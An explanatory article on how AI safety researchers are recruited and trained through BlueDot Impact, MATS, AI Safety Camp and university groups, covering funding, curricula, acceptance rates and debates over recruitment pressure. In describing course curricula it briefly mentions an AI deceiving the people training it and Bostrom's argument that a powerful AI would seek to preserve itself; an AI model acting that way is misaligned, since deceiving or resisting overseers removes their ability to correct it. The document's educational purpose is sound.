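# How AI safety researchers are recruited and trained: BlueDot Impact, MATS, AI Safety Camp and university groups

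## The route into AI safety research and the programs along it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because they pursue aims their makers never intended or because people misuse them. Technical researchers look for better ways to train, test, interpret and contain AI models. Others work on policy and governance, which covers the laws, standards and institutions under which companies build and release the models. The field is small. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that it had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical work, up from a total of about 400 in 2022.

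Funders and organizers of AI safety research have thought the field short of people more or less from the start. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began supporting the field in 2015. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalled in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that a lack of talent and strategic clarity held the work back at first, and that the early money went mostly to talent pipelines and young research centers. By early 2025, the funder's technical team thought that more capable models had made safety experiments easier to run, and that the main limits on progress, which had once included a lack of useful research paradigms, were now money and people.

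The training organizations make a similar case. MATS (2026), which runs the field's largest research fellowship, describes its purpose as solving a "talent pipeline bottleneck". BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs free introductory courses, says on its *About us* page that "too few people" are working to make AI go well. These organizations are well placed to see who gets hired and what work goes undone, but they also run or fund training, so they have reasons to find it necessary. A low headcount amounts to a shortage only if useful work is going undone and someone is willing to pay for it.

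Field-building means enlarging or improving a research field by recruiting, training, connecting and placing people, rather than by doing the research. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek also includes career advice, advice to donors and coordination between organizations. In practice, field-building and research overlap. Open Philanthropy wrote in an open call for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, that it did not mainly intend to fund direct work but expected many grants to include some. Running a training program is field-building, for example, but a fellow may publish a research paper during the program.

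### The usual stages

Suppose Hanna, a second-year computer science student, reads an article about the risks of AI and wants to know more. She joins her university's AI safety group or signs up for an online course. Either way, she spends some weeks reading and discussing the subject in a small group, for free. By the end she knows roughly what the field covers and has met a few people who take the risks seriously. BlueDot Impact has raised $71 million for its courses, grants and in-person programs, which cover biosecurity as well as AI. Student groups can also receive large grants. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) records one of $1,170,000 for the running costs of two groups, at Harvard and MIT.

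Hanna's next step is a part-time project alongside her degree, either through her student group or through a volunteer-founded program such as AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams. There she works on an unanswered question for the first time, produces a piece of writing she can show others, and perhaps finds a mentor who will vouch for her. The research itself may not matter much. In the comments under *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), one of the organizers guessed that most of the value of their student projects lay in building skills, and admitted telling students that some projects were probably of no use to the field. Donors cover the organizing costs, which can be low. The first AI Safety Camp cost €11,572, or about €550 for each of its 21 attendees, excluding some items that the organizers paid for themselves.

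The next stage, and the expensive one, is the full-time fellowship, in which participants spend a few months on one project under an established researcher. For its ten-week autumn 2026 program, MATS offered fellows a stipend of $5,000 a month and a further $8,000 a month for computing power, along with housing, meals and travel. While raising money for MATS's 2026 programs, Ryan Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. Other programs pay similar amounts. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists £15,000 for thirteen weeks at LASR Labs in London and $8,400 a month for five months at the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley. Philanthropists fund much of this. Hanna gains both training and a credential, since, as Żurek points out, a fellowship also helps candidates persuade employers that they are committed to the field.

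The last step is a job at an AI company, a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, or a nonprofit. Her employer now pays her, though at a nonprofit the salary may well come from the same donors who paid for her fellowship. MATS also offers a newer step between fellowship and job, a residency for up to 30 people a year. Residents pursue their own research for six to 24 months on salaries that Larkin lists at $155,000 to $285,000.

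Hanna took the standard route, but many people skip parts of it. Astra requires no previous experience in AI safety. Anthropic's fellowship has admitted physicists and mathematicians, and requires neither a doctorate nor previous work in machine learning. Many participants in the first AI Safety Camp were already junior researchers. Berger, who praises MATS, mentions in a footnote that his wife joined its staff as a research manager after ten years as a data scientist at Uber. Żurek went from organizing an effective altruism community to a track of the Astra Fellowship for field-builders, and had been in AI safety for four months when the review of the field's talent needs was published.

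### How the programs began

AI Safety Camp is the oldest of the programs described here. In November 2017 Linda Linsefors went to an effective altruism conference in London looking for people to do safety research with, and left with a loose plan to rent a venue and invite others. Five teams met for ten days on Gran Canaria in April 2018. The organizers wanted an "on-ramp" for people who already cared about AI safety, and they saw that few experts had time to train anybody. They had this problem themselves when many of the senior researchers they asked for advice were slow to reply.

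Introductory teaching came later. Before 2021, someone who wanted to learn the subject had to work through years of blog posts or find a researcher willing to explain it. After a conversation in November 2020, Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, drew up a reading list for the local discussion group. The list became the AGI Safety Fundamentals course (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work). A trial round ran from January to March 2021, mainly for leaders of other local groups, and a public round with 168 participants followed that summer. The team behind the course set up BlueDot Impact in 2022 to focus only on courses. BlueDot's timeline dates its "first AI safety course" to 2022, which is correct for the organization, but the course itself began in 2021.

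The start date of MATS also needs care. In early December 2021, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, announced that it had been running a trial of its "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" program for six weeks, which puts the start in late October. One researcher, Evan Hubinger, did all the mentoring. Berger traces the program to a $250,000 grant in 2019, but the recipients were then students whose side project was a summer program to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first cohort of MATS proper had five fellows, and the program had no permanent full-time staff at the time.

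The Harvard AI Safety Team began in the spring of 2022, The Harvard Crimson reported a year later. Its founder, Alexander Davies, had come across arguments about the dangers of powerful AI while doing machine learning research as an undergraduate. At the start of that autumn, about 15 Harvard and MIT students met weekly to read papers. Three months later there were two large organizations, the Harvard team and MIT AI Alignment, and their introductory program was adapted from Ngo's curriculum. The Harvard group has since renamed itself the AI Safety Student Team.

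### Effective altruism and the few funders

Nearly all of these programs grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers can do the most good. Its members had promoted AI risk as a priority for years before there was any organized way to study it, so there were motivated people with no program to join. The effective altruism group in Cambridge ran the first rounds of AGI Safety Fundamentals. The first AI Safety Camp kept its money in Effective Altruism Netherlands' account and passed what was left to the Czech effective altruism association.

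Some organizers have tried to widen the appeal. The Harvard and MIT groups advertised AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) mainly as an interesting technical puzzle and put less weight on its altruistic importance. They thought this approach worked well. Others still tend to look inward. Żurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community, and that organizers of effective altruism groups came closest. When a reader questioned this, Żurek answered that such people exist but are hard to find. Another reader still found the claim astounding and pointed to the environmental, labor and social-justice movements, which have done exactly this sort of work for decades. That seems a fair point, since some organizations in these movements, such as the Sierra Club, are well known.

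The field's funding is more concentrated than its people are. Żurek thinks Coefficient Giving likely supplies "way over 50%" of philanthropic funds for AI safety, and the forum version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes it as the largest funder by a long way. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Its grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. These figures give an idea of the size of the donor the training programs rely on, but they don't measure its spending on training, since many student-group and similar grants fall under a separate capacity-building program.

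MATS has depended on Open Philanthropy since its first program, for which the funder gave $195,000. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* entry for the second cohort comes to $1,008,127. Kidd still described MATS as well funded by Open Philanthropy when appealing for more money. A count of funders can also overstate their variety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) warns that some sums may appear twice, for instance where Coefficient Giving donates to BlueDot, which makes grants of its own.

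This matters to a newcomer because one donor's limits constrain the whole field. Żurek reports that Coefficient Giving can't fund whole categories of project because of constraints on its public positioning, and that only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety, too few to look at every promising proposal. More donors may be coming. Żurek thought that if Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public, this would probably bring in far more money than the field was ready to manage.

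AI companies have also begun to pay for training directly. More than 200 people have gone through the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025. Fellows work for four months on questions that fit the company's research priorities, with about $15,000 a month for computing. Over 35% of past fellows have joined Anthropic full-time. OpenAI (2026) followed with a pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 and offers a stipend, computing support and mentors, but no access to the company's internal systems. For Hanna, these are two more places to apply. The programs also give the companies whose products raise the safety questions more influence over which questions newcomers learn to ask.

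### The numbers in 2026

Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, and puts acceptance rates below 3% at many of the programs. Both figures need some caution because they come from a single-author review that draws partly on Żurek's own unpublished work. The acceptance rates rest entirely on that work, and the review doesn't break down the total. Kidd planned for 120 fellows in each of the winter and summer cohorts at MATS, and the program added its first autumn cohort in 2026, so MATS, the largest fellowship, can account for only a few hundred of the total. The rest must come from many smaller programs, some of them short or remote, and the total depends heavily on which of those count as fellowships.

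Other figures for acceptance rates are a little higher. Coefficient Giving estimates 4 to 7% for MATS. Larkin cites a May 2026 roadmap that lists rates of about 3 to 10% for selective full-time programs, closer to 20% for part-time remote ones, and about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications for the Anthropic Fellows Program. Part-time programs may have higher rates because, with no housing to provide and little or no pay, they can take more people for the same money.

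An applicant's chance of getting in somewhere can be higher than any one program's acceptance rate. If Hanna applied to five fellowships that each accept 3% of applicants, and their decisions were independent, her chance of at least one offer would be 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. The true figure for an average applicant is probably lower, because the programs look for similar people and tend to turn down the same ones. But Żurek notes that a good match for MATS may be a poor one for Astra, and vice versa. Żurek also notes that a rejection may depend a good deal on luck, because reviewers facing thousands of applications have little time for each.

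At the 2026 total, fellowships would turn out about twice as many people in one year as McAleese estimated the whole field employed in 2025. The two numbers measure different things, since McAleese counted full-time work and Żurek counted people leaving programs that mostly last a few months. Some of those people will already have had jobs in the field or will go on to a second fellowship.

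## Introductory courses and university groups

Newcomers who start with an online course or a campus group will probably spend their first weeks following a format that began with AGI Safety Fundamentals.

### The AGI Safety Fundamentals format

*AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (Ngo, 2021) described a course that anyone could apply to. The organizers sorted participants into groups of four to six with similar knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, and gave each group a facilitator. Every week, participants read about four set texts, which usually took between 80 minutes and two hours, and picked one of two exercises. The group then met for an hour and a half to discuss them. Facilitators earned $1,000 for two to three hours a week over eight weeks. After the last readings, participants had about four weeks to work on their own projects, which they presented at a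 closing session. Ngo hoped the projects would get participants past discussing other people's ideas.

The first half of the curriculum covered the reasons to think AGI could be dangerous. After an optional session on the basics of machine learning, week one covered what AGI might be and when it might arrive, including a forecast that it would probably be feasible within four decades. Week two was about the goals such a system might develop, and it distinguished two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of writing a training reward that captures what people want. Inner alignment is the problem that a system trained on a good reward may still learn to pursue something else. Participants also read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any goal would give a powerful AI reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. Week three covered how misaligned goals might lead to catastrophe,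 for instance if an AI deceived the people training it.

The second half turned to possible solutions. Week four covered ways of training AI on human behavior and judgments, and week five covered ways of splitting a hard task into pieces small enough for people to check. Week six introduced interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's more mathematical approach. Week seven covered governance.

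A reader who had taken the first round pointed out that the required texts for week two on this list all assumed AGI would have large-scale goals. The reader had once assumed the same, until an essay by Ngo in the earlier version showed that it wasn't logically necessary. Ngo agreed that participants should consider the question and swapped in part of a report by Joe Carlsmith that covers it. A substitution like this can determine whether newcomers realize that a premise is disputed.

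The course taught no programming either. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, which presented a rival course, called Ngo's the best conceptual overview available but said that no course yet introduced students to safety research based on experiments with machine learning.

Ngo's reading list was public, so other groups could adopt it. By 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) was referring group organizers to it and to a version in which participants do all the reading during a two-hour meeting. Northwestern University's *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* still drew most of its material from AI Safety Fundamentals, the course's later name. At MIT, the summer 2026 syllabus in MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* keeps outer alignment, inner alignment and threat models in the same order. It adds newer topics such as AI control (keeping a model from doing damage even if it is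 misaligned), tort law and export controls on China.

### BlueDot's courses and its turn toward placement

BlueDot Impact replaced its own versions of these courses in 2025. OpenAI's announcement in December 2024 of o3, a reasoning model whose test results surprised even experts, had convinced BlueDot that the courses were too narrow for what was coming. After interviewing more than 50 people in the field about what to teach instead, it settled on "defence in depth", the principle of using several independent safeguards that back each other up, as in nuclear reactors and airliners. For AI, this means trying to prevent the training of dangerous models, detect dangerous abilities, constrain what models can do, help society withstand attacks and help it adapt. These tasks need treaty negotiators and biosecurity specialists as well as alignment researchers, so one general course was no longer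 enough.

Most people now begin with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course, which takes 25 hours over either five days or five weeks. Each day or week includes three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour video call with a facilitator and about eight other participants. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course has the same format but takes 30 hours and assumes some knowledge of how language models are trained. A third course, on governance, takes 25 hours. Participants with coding experience can go on to a 30-hour project sprint, which is in effect the final project of Ngo's course turned into a separate program. BlueDot Impact pairs them with an expert who meets them weekly.

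The larger change is in what BlueDot does beyond teaching. It now describes itself to technical applicants as running "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Its staff look for promising participants during a course, then introduce them to hiring managers and people who run fellowships.

It also gives them money. The first 77 rapid grants came to just over $50,000, or roughly $650 each, and mostly paid for computing. But some of the grants that BlueDot Impact thought most valuable were for other things, so it began to treat rapid grants as "bets on talented people" and raised the limit to $10,000, and later to $20,000. According to BlueDot Impact's *Grants*, it has paid out $4.3 million in 1,359 rapid grants and $5.3 million in 84 career transition grants, which give people moving into the field full-time an average of about $63,000 each.

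The residential programs are for still fewer people. At the first incubator week, seven participants spent five days in BlueDot's office looking for projects. According to BlueDot Impact's *A BlueDot Incubator v1*, the organizers aimed to find at least one pair of co-founders and were not yet sure afterwards whether they had. Participants now normally come in pairs to test whether they work well together, and they can pitch for up to $200,000. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* lists 50 past participants and a $2,000 reward for referring someone who is accepted. According to BlueDot Impact's *Programs*, the next addition is the Deep Field Fellowship, which will run in San Francisco from February 1 to March 26, 2027. BlueDot will pay for flights, housing and food. The fellowship is for people who have decided to work full-time on making AI go well but are new to the field or know only one part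 of it.

BlueDot has two main reasons for this shift. First, it wants the field to grow. In BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio*, it estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and argued that the number needed to reach 100,000 by 2030. Second, it considers founders especially valuable because an organization can achieve far more than any one employee. Founders can help meet the 2030 target only if they go on to hire a great many people. The shift is less sudden than it looks, since BlueDot was already talking about helping people make "the career-switching leap" when it launched in 2022. It then expected participants to switch careers because they had studied together and looked into the options, whereas now its staff choose some of them and help them make the change.

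### What a university group does

*Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, published three months after the group started, described its aim as encouraging undergraduates to pursue careers in technical AI safety. It reported that nearly all of the group's active members were seriously considering such careers.

That autumn, Harvard's group and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) ran an introductory fellowship together. More than 230 people applied and about 130 enrolled, in 13 reading groups. The organizers extended Ngo's curriculum to ten weekly two-hour meetings, with food. Everyone read during the meeting, because people understood and discussed the texts better right after reading them. The organizers also tried different readings with different groups and dropped those that worked poorly. Only about 60 participants were still attending by the time of *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI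 Alignment*. The organizers thought they had introduced the technical material too late. Many participants liked the interpretability readings best, but these came in weeks seven and eight, after a good number had left. Attrition was higher at MIT, which had no office and had started later.

Besides the reading groups, the organizers ran two retreats for a total of 85 people, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. Several participants said afterwards that they were significantly more likely to work in the field. A research program matched 20 students with mentors, but it began in late October and most of the students got little done. Harvard's office gave members a place to work and run into each other. Running all of this took more than a dozen organizers, each working over ten hours a week.

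The Harvard group, now called AISST, had around 95 members in 2025, up from the 35 reported by The Harvard Crimson in March 2023. According to MAIA's *Get Involved*, the fall 2026 fellowship lasts eight weeks, with about ten fellows and two facilitators in each section. Meetings include dinner, and fellows have no work between them. Those who finish can apply for membership, which includes 24-hour office access, computing power, weekly research discussions and technical training. A bootcamp outside term aims to teach students who know Python and some linear algebra to reproduce machine learning papers. The two groups also hold a weekend retreat each semester.

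Few other groups have such resources. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative accepted about 58 of 150 applicants for its technical fellowship in fall 2025 and 68 of 88 the following spring. About half of each technical cohort was still attending at the end, much the same share as at Harvard and MIT three years earlier, while the policy course kept about 85%. The group also tried giving around 40 people a demanding technical curriculum with help on request, and only two still work with the organizers. It plans to change its fellowship in the opposite direction from Harvard and MIT in 2022, with less technical material and more on why AI safety matters.

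Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024, exists partly to make such groups easier to start and run. In 2025 it took over Open Philanthropy's funding of AI safety groups and combined it with mentoring in the Pathfinder Fellowship. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) explains that a group gets $500 at first, then an amount based on a budget its organizers draw up with a mentor. The mentors are experienced organizers who hold regular calls with newer ones. Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million to fund all its programs for two years. Kairos now plans to pay for regional organizers who would each look after several groups.

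The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, counts AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Its staff want to find capable students at the others and persuade them to start groups. They admit that this is a lot to ask, because a founder has to become "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone, and often has other ambitious plans.

### How hard to recruit

The case for recruiting hard rests on the beliefs that there is little time left and that a few people will do most of the good. Kairos once worried that students would take too long to become useful. It used to estimate one to three years for the best people in its programs, and now estimates five to nine months. It also thinks short residential workshops are the best way it knows to get people already familiar with AI safety to take the final step into full-time work. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative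 Retrospective 2025-2026*, by Khire, yix and colleagues, mainly advises other groups to pick out talented people during the fellowship and invest heavily in them. The organizers recommend frequent one-to-one conversations because they think few people change their career plans after only reading blogs and hearing talks. Dewi Erwan, BlueDot's chief executive, takes a similar line, and MATS's *BlueDot Impact (Dewi Erwan)* lists persuading "a specific high-value group of people to go all-in" among the projects for fellows.

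Kairos's estimate covers only the participants Kairos considers most promising, perhaps the top 10% in its research program and the top 30% in Pathfinder. Kairos attributes the faster pace mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, and its examples include people dropping out of university. One organizer had already argued in *Challenges for EA student group organizers* that undergraduates should often put coursework second. That may be right if powerful AI is two or three years away, but if it is 15 years away, students who left early will have given up a degree for a head start that made little difference.

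Critics worry about how students come to believe that time is short. Dave Banerjee had just resigned as president of Columbia's effective altruism group when he wrote *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023). Three months after joining, he was flown to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat, where nearly everyone he met told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He knew too little to argue, so he nodded along and went home convinced. Months later he felt he had been "duped". He thinks retreats have this effect because newcomers are in a strange place, want to fit in, and have no time to look up counterarguments between conversations.

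Banerjee's account of his own work as an organizer may be more damaging. At the end of an introductory course, he asked five participants to name the world's most pressing problem. Two said AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. He urged those two to apply for conferences and workshops and did not follow up with the other three. This rewarded agreement, though he hadn't intended it to. He also thought student organizers were paid far too much for work that volunteers do in other clubs. (Under Pathfinder, only some graduate students may receive a stipend.) Banerjee added that he had probably overestimated the influence of facilitators, since the people who became most involved tended to have similar views already.

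Pressure can also put people off. Theo Hawking had known about effective altruism for years before university, but found the local group too eager. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (Hawking, 2022) gives the example of an offer to go for a walk with a committee member and get career advice, which reminded Hawking of student religious groups. Hawking argued that such tactics drive away the people the movement most needs. A group would have trouble noticing this, because it can't count the students who leave after a first look.

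The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, was the first to reply to Banerjee, and largely agreed. He too had felt pressure to hold particular beliefs, and pointed out that new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He suggested that AI safety should have its own movement, separate from effective altruism. This would make it clear to students what they were joining, though it wouldn't make a retreat any less persuasive. *University groups as impact-driven truth-seeking teams* proposed that groups investigate questions from first principles instead of persuading students to accept the movement's existing answers.

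The dispute reached the newspapers in July 2023, when the Washington Post published a story about wealthy donors recruiting students at elite universities. The story, which the Anchorage Daily News also ran as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), said donors such as Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried had pushed "doomsayers" from the margins of the tech industry into the mainstream. An Open Philanthropy employee replied in the forum thread *Washington Post article about EA university groups* that AI could threaten billions of lives and that the funder was very excited by the groups' work. If the danger is real, it is a good reason to fund student groups, but this doesn't answer Banerjee, who accepted that AI safety might be the most important problem but objected to how students were reaching that conclusion.

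A more recent account suggests that intense events can affect people without changing their plans. *Are we cooked?*, by a Carnegie Mellon student who blogs as edwardf8, describes the Harvard and MIT retreat in March 2026. The student arrived believing that students should not drop out. One day, conversation ran from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m. the next day. Other participants questioned the student's plan for an academic career, arguing that it might have too little impact in the time left. The student came away taking short timelines more seriously and felt "alone" for several days, as others had after similar workshops, but still meant to go to graduate school. This is only one person's experience, and the student had arrived with firm opinions, written down on the flight there. Banerjee, three months into the subject, had much less basis for disagreeing.

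Investing in a few people also makes sense only if organizers can tell which people to choose. Yale's effective altruism group interviewed 151 applicants for its introductory fellowship in five rounds between 2018 and 2020, and later found that interview scores did not predict how engaged the fellows became. If a group admits only high scorers, however, their scores will all be close together, and a real link between score and engagement may not show up. The organizers acknowledged this concern, especially for two rounds in which they took about 15 people from 37 and 40 interviewed. In the spring rounds they admitted most applicants, so scores should have varied more among those admitted. But everyone interviewed had already filled in a form, done some reading and turned up, which may have removed the least interested. The finding gives a group little reason to trust fine distinctions between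 keen applicants, but it is weaker evidence about whether to select at all.

Watching people work is probably a better way to choose them than interviewing them. Georgia Tech now gives would-be organizers a two-week trial, and BlueDot can observe participants throughout a course before it backs anyone. But the people organizers pick also get introductions, workshop places and grants. Some may do well because of that support, which makes it harder to tell whether they were good choices.

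## Supervised research at MATS and AI Safety Camp

### From application to extension

A MATS fellowship begins with a general application that takes an hour or two. Applicants choose one or more broad tracks, such as theory or policy, and those who pass then apply to individual streams. MATS's *Summer 2026* compares this second step to applying to PhD supervisors. The comparison is apt because a stream's mentors rank the applicants and strongly influence what the fellows work on.

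How much say fellows have in choosing their projects depends on the stream. In summer 2026, a team building cybersecurity benchmarks planned to give its fellows a direction and let them decide how to pursue it. Abram Demski, who studies the conditions under which people could justifiably trust an AI system, wanted to settle on topics with his fellows by about the second week. A coalition of mentors called the "megastream" started with a pitch session at which dozens of researchers from AI companies and nonprofits described projects they would like to supervise. Fellows then had about a week to try projects out before stating their preferences.

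Fellows work full-time, usually from an office in Berkeley or London, and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who follows the project and helps when it stalls. Research managers may also give career advice and help with publication (MATS, 2026). *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that the median fellow said they got 10% more done because of research management and valued it at $1,000, while the median mentor valued it at $3,000.

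MATS fellows normally submit a research plan partway through the program and present a poster at a closing symposium. The program's ten or twelve weeks are rarely long enough to finish a study. Fellows who stayed on in spring 2024 told MATS that they had only begun to build momentum by the end of the main program and were far from having publishable results.

For this reason MATS offers a funded extension of six to 12 months. To get it, fellows need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers assess their plan and poster without knowing whose they are. About 75% of fellows continue after the first three months, and MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the program.

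For the 12 weeks of summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, along with housing, meals and travel. In winter 2023-24, when money was tighter, it had cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30, after a survey in which the average former fellow said they would have come for $13.50. The saving paid for about 18 more places. Stipends are rising again, to $6,400 a month for winter 2027. Computing budgets have grown much faster, from a little over $4,000 a month in summer 2026 to $8,000 that autumn and up to $16,000 for technical tracks in winter 2027.

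The program has also grown, from 63 fellows in winter 2023-24 to 77 a year later, 98 in summer 2025 and about 120 in summer 2026, while the number of mentors rose from about 20 to about 100. With its first autumn cohort, MATS went from two cohorts a year to three and added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organizations.

### How MATS chooses mentors

MATS turns away most of the people who apply to be mentors, even though senior researchers are short of time. For winter 2024-25, 87 people applied and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to have room for 80.

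Twelve advisors from research nonprofits, AI companies, policy institutes and grantmakers rated these applicants from 1 to 10, mostly sticking to fields they knew. The median applicant got four ratings. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of 7 or more, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to keep a variety of research in the program. It calls this a "chain of trust", in which MATS picks the advisors, who pick the mentors, who pick the fellows, who often pick the projects. MATS staff oversee each step but don't need to be experts in every branch of the field.

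Before this, MATS's executives had chosen the mentors themselves, with informal advice from experts. In the resulting cohort, 52% of the final presentations involved interpretability, and Rocket and colleagues planned an advisory board and a more varied mix of research. The new process shifted the mix away from interpretability, whose researchers made up 28% of those who applied to mentor in winter 2024-25 but 18% of those accepted. Researchers working on oversight and control made up 21% of applicants and 29% of those accepted.

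At first MATS kept the names private so that the advisors could be frank. A reader objected that statistics about the advisors' fields gave outsiders no real way to check their judgment, and MATS later named ten of the twelve. At least four of the ten, Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez, Buck Shlegeris and Marius Hobbhahn, have been MATS mentors. MATS disregards advisors' ratings of themselves. Even so, a fairly small circle of established researchers has a lot of influence over the kinds of research newcomers learn to do.

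### Selecting the summer 2026 fellows

Much of the public information about how MATS selects fellows comes from an unsigned analysis of MATS data, dated May 10, 2026 and posted on a website other than MATS's own. It uses internal application records and was written to improve selection for the autumn cohort, so it is best read as a working document.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. A language model first screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then graded the rest. Around 600 were meant to go on to the mentors, who ranked the applicants to their own streams. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list.

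In earlier years, each stream reviewed its own applicants, which made more work for everyone. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an account of the summer 2024 application, reports that ten of the 18 mentors in one part of the form set their own questions, some of which required several hundred words.

For the empirical track, by far the largest, *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the formula that MATS used to decide who reached the mentors:

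Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams they are interested in, 0.85 if it is "adjacent" and 0.60 if it is "distant".

Suppose Hanna applies and scores 8 out of 10 for research skills, 7 for machine learning, 6 for software, 5 for mathematics and 6 for soft skills (real scores run from 0 to 4). Her technical execution score is 6.3. If her experience is a direct match, her total is 0.50 × 8 + 0.35 × 6.3 + 0.15 × 6, or about 7.1. If it is adjacent, her research score drops to 6.8 and her total to 6.5. If it is distant, they drop to 4.8 and 5.5. Perfect technical scores would add only 1.3 points, less than the 1.6 she loses by coming from a distant field.

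That is a heavy penalty in a program that says it looks for people traditional routes overlook. The analysis also found that references from AI safety organizations counted for more than any other kind, and recommended pointing these out to mentors. This may well help mentors find people who will succeed, but it also favors applicants who already know someone in the field.

The score agreed fairly well with the mentors' choices. In a random pair of applicants, one ranked by at least one stream and one ranked by none, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure overstates the agreement, because a low score kept most people from reaching a mentor. Among those who did reach one, the figure was 68%. The cut-off was looser than the figure of 600 suggests, since 791 people applied to streams on the empirical track alone. They included 16%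 of the 336 people in the lowest-scoring fifth, but streams ranked only about three people from that fifth.

MATS began using CodeSignal's test of general programming ability in winter 2023-24 so that mentors would not have to test applicants themselves. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that in three later cohorts, applicants with higher scores were considerably more likely to get in, but among those admitted, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that the test, education, experience and, where available, reviewers' scores together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. The table shows these results alongside the average ratings in *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*.

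| Cohort | Mean mentor rating (out of 10) | Fellows rated 8 or higher | Correlation of coding test with rating | Variation in ratings explained by application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 7.20 | 22% | no figure | no figure |
| Winter 2024-25 | 7.34 | 33% | −0.11 | 8% |
| Summer 2025 | 7.16 | 25% | −0.18 | 34% |
| Winter 2026 | 7.52 | 40% | +0.02 | 26% |

As with Yale's interviews, these results probably understate how informative applications are, because only people who got in have ratings. Someone who got in with a poor coding score must usually have impressed the mentor in another way. But each model covered fewer than 70 fellows, so several unrelated measures could explain roughly a tenth of the variation by chance.

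The analysis recommended that MATS stop relying on the coding test and concluded that applications mainly help identify people who are unlikely to succeed. Choosing between two strong candidates is mostly guesswork, partly because success depends so much on the project and on how well the fellow and mentor get along. Mentors also want different skills. Those in interpretability put most weight on mathematics and research skills, while those in control and oversight cared more about software engineering and soft skills.

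### Whether fellows are getting better or worse

In November 2025 Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, published *AI safety undervalues founders*, which argued that the field should grow 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. Kidd was not very worried that growth would lower the field's quality, because he thought programs such as MATS could keep their standards high. He said MATS had raised its bar with every cohort for four years.

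Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, was astonished. He thought it "very very obvious" that the typical fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts. He said that at the end of the program, half of recent fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human existence, and that they lost interest when he tried to discuss strategy. He conceded that they might be better at machine learning, but expected them to contribute less to the field.

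Kidd replied that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all risen. He rejected the claim about half of fellows. He thought Habryka had instead noticed a move from theoretical work toward experiments, which Kidd welcomed. MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but fellows preferred its seminars. It had also dropped the AI Safety Fundamentals course that incoming fellows used to take, partly because of fellows' feedback.

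Habryka answered that he would expect a falling acceptance rate if he were right, because as a fellowship becomes more prestigious, more people learn to look like good candidates and the measures MATS uses become less reliable. He suspected that ratings had risen because MATS had taken on more mentors who mainly wanted machine learning skill. Kidd largely agreed but considered this a strength of the program.

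A MATS mentor, apparently Richard Ngo, who wrote the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, was less concerned with whether fellows cared about existential risk than with whether they wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works. Most of the projects at a recent poster session had struck him as "shallow". He blamed the incentives, since a fellow's career benefits most from a project that others can easily recognize as an achievement. He had spent his own internship in 2017 mostly sitting and thinking, and had produced only some blog posts. For his latest stream, he chose people who would be happy to do the same.

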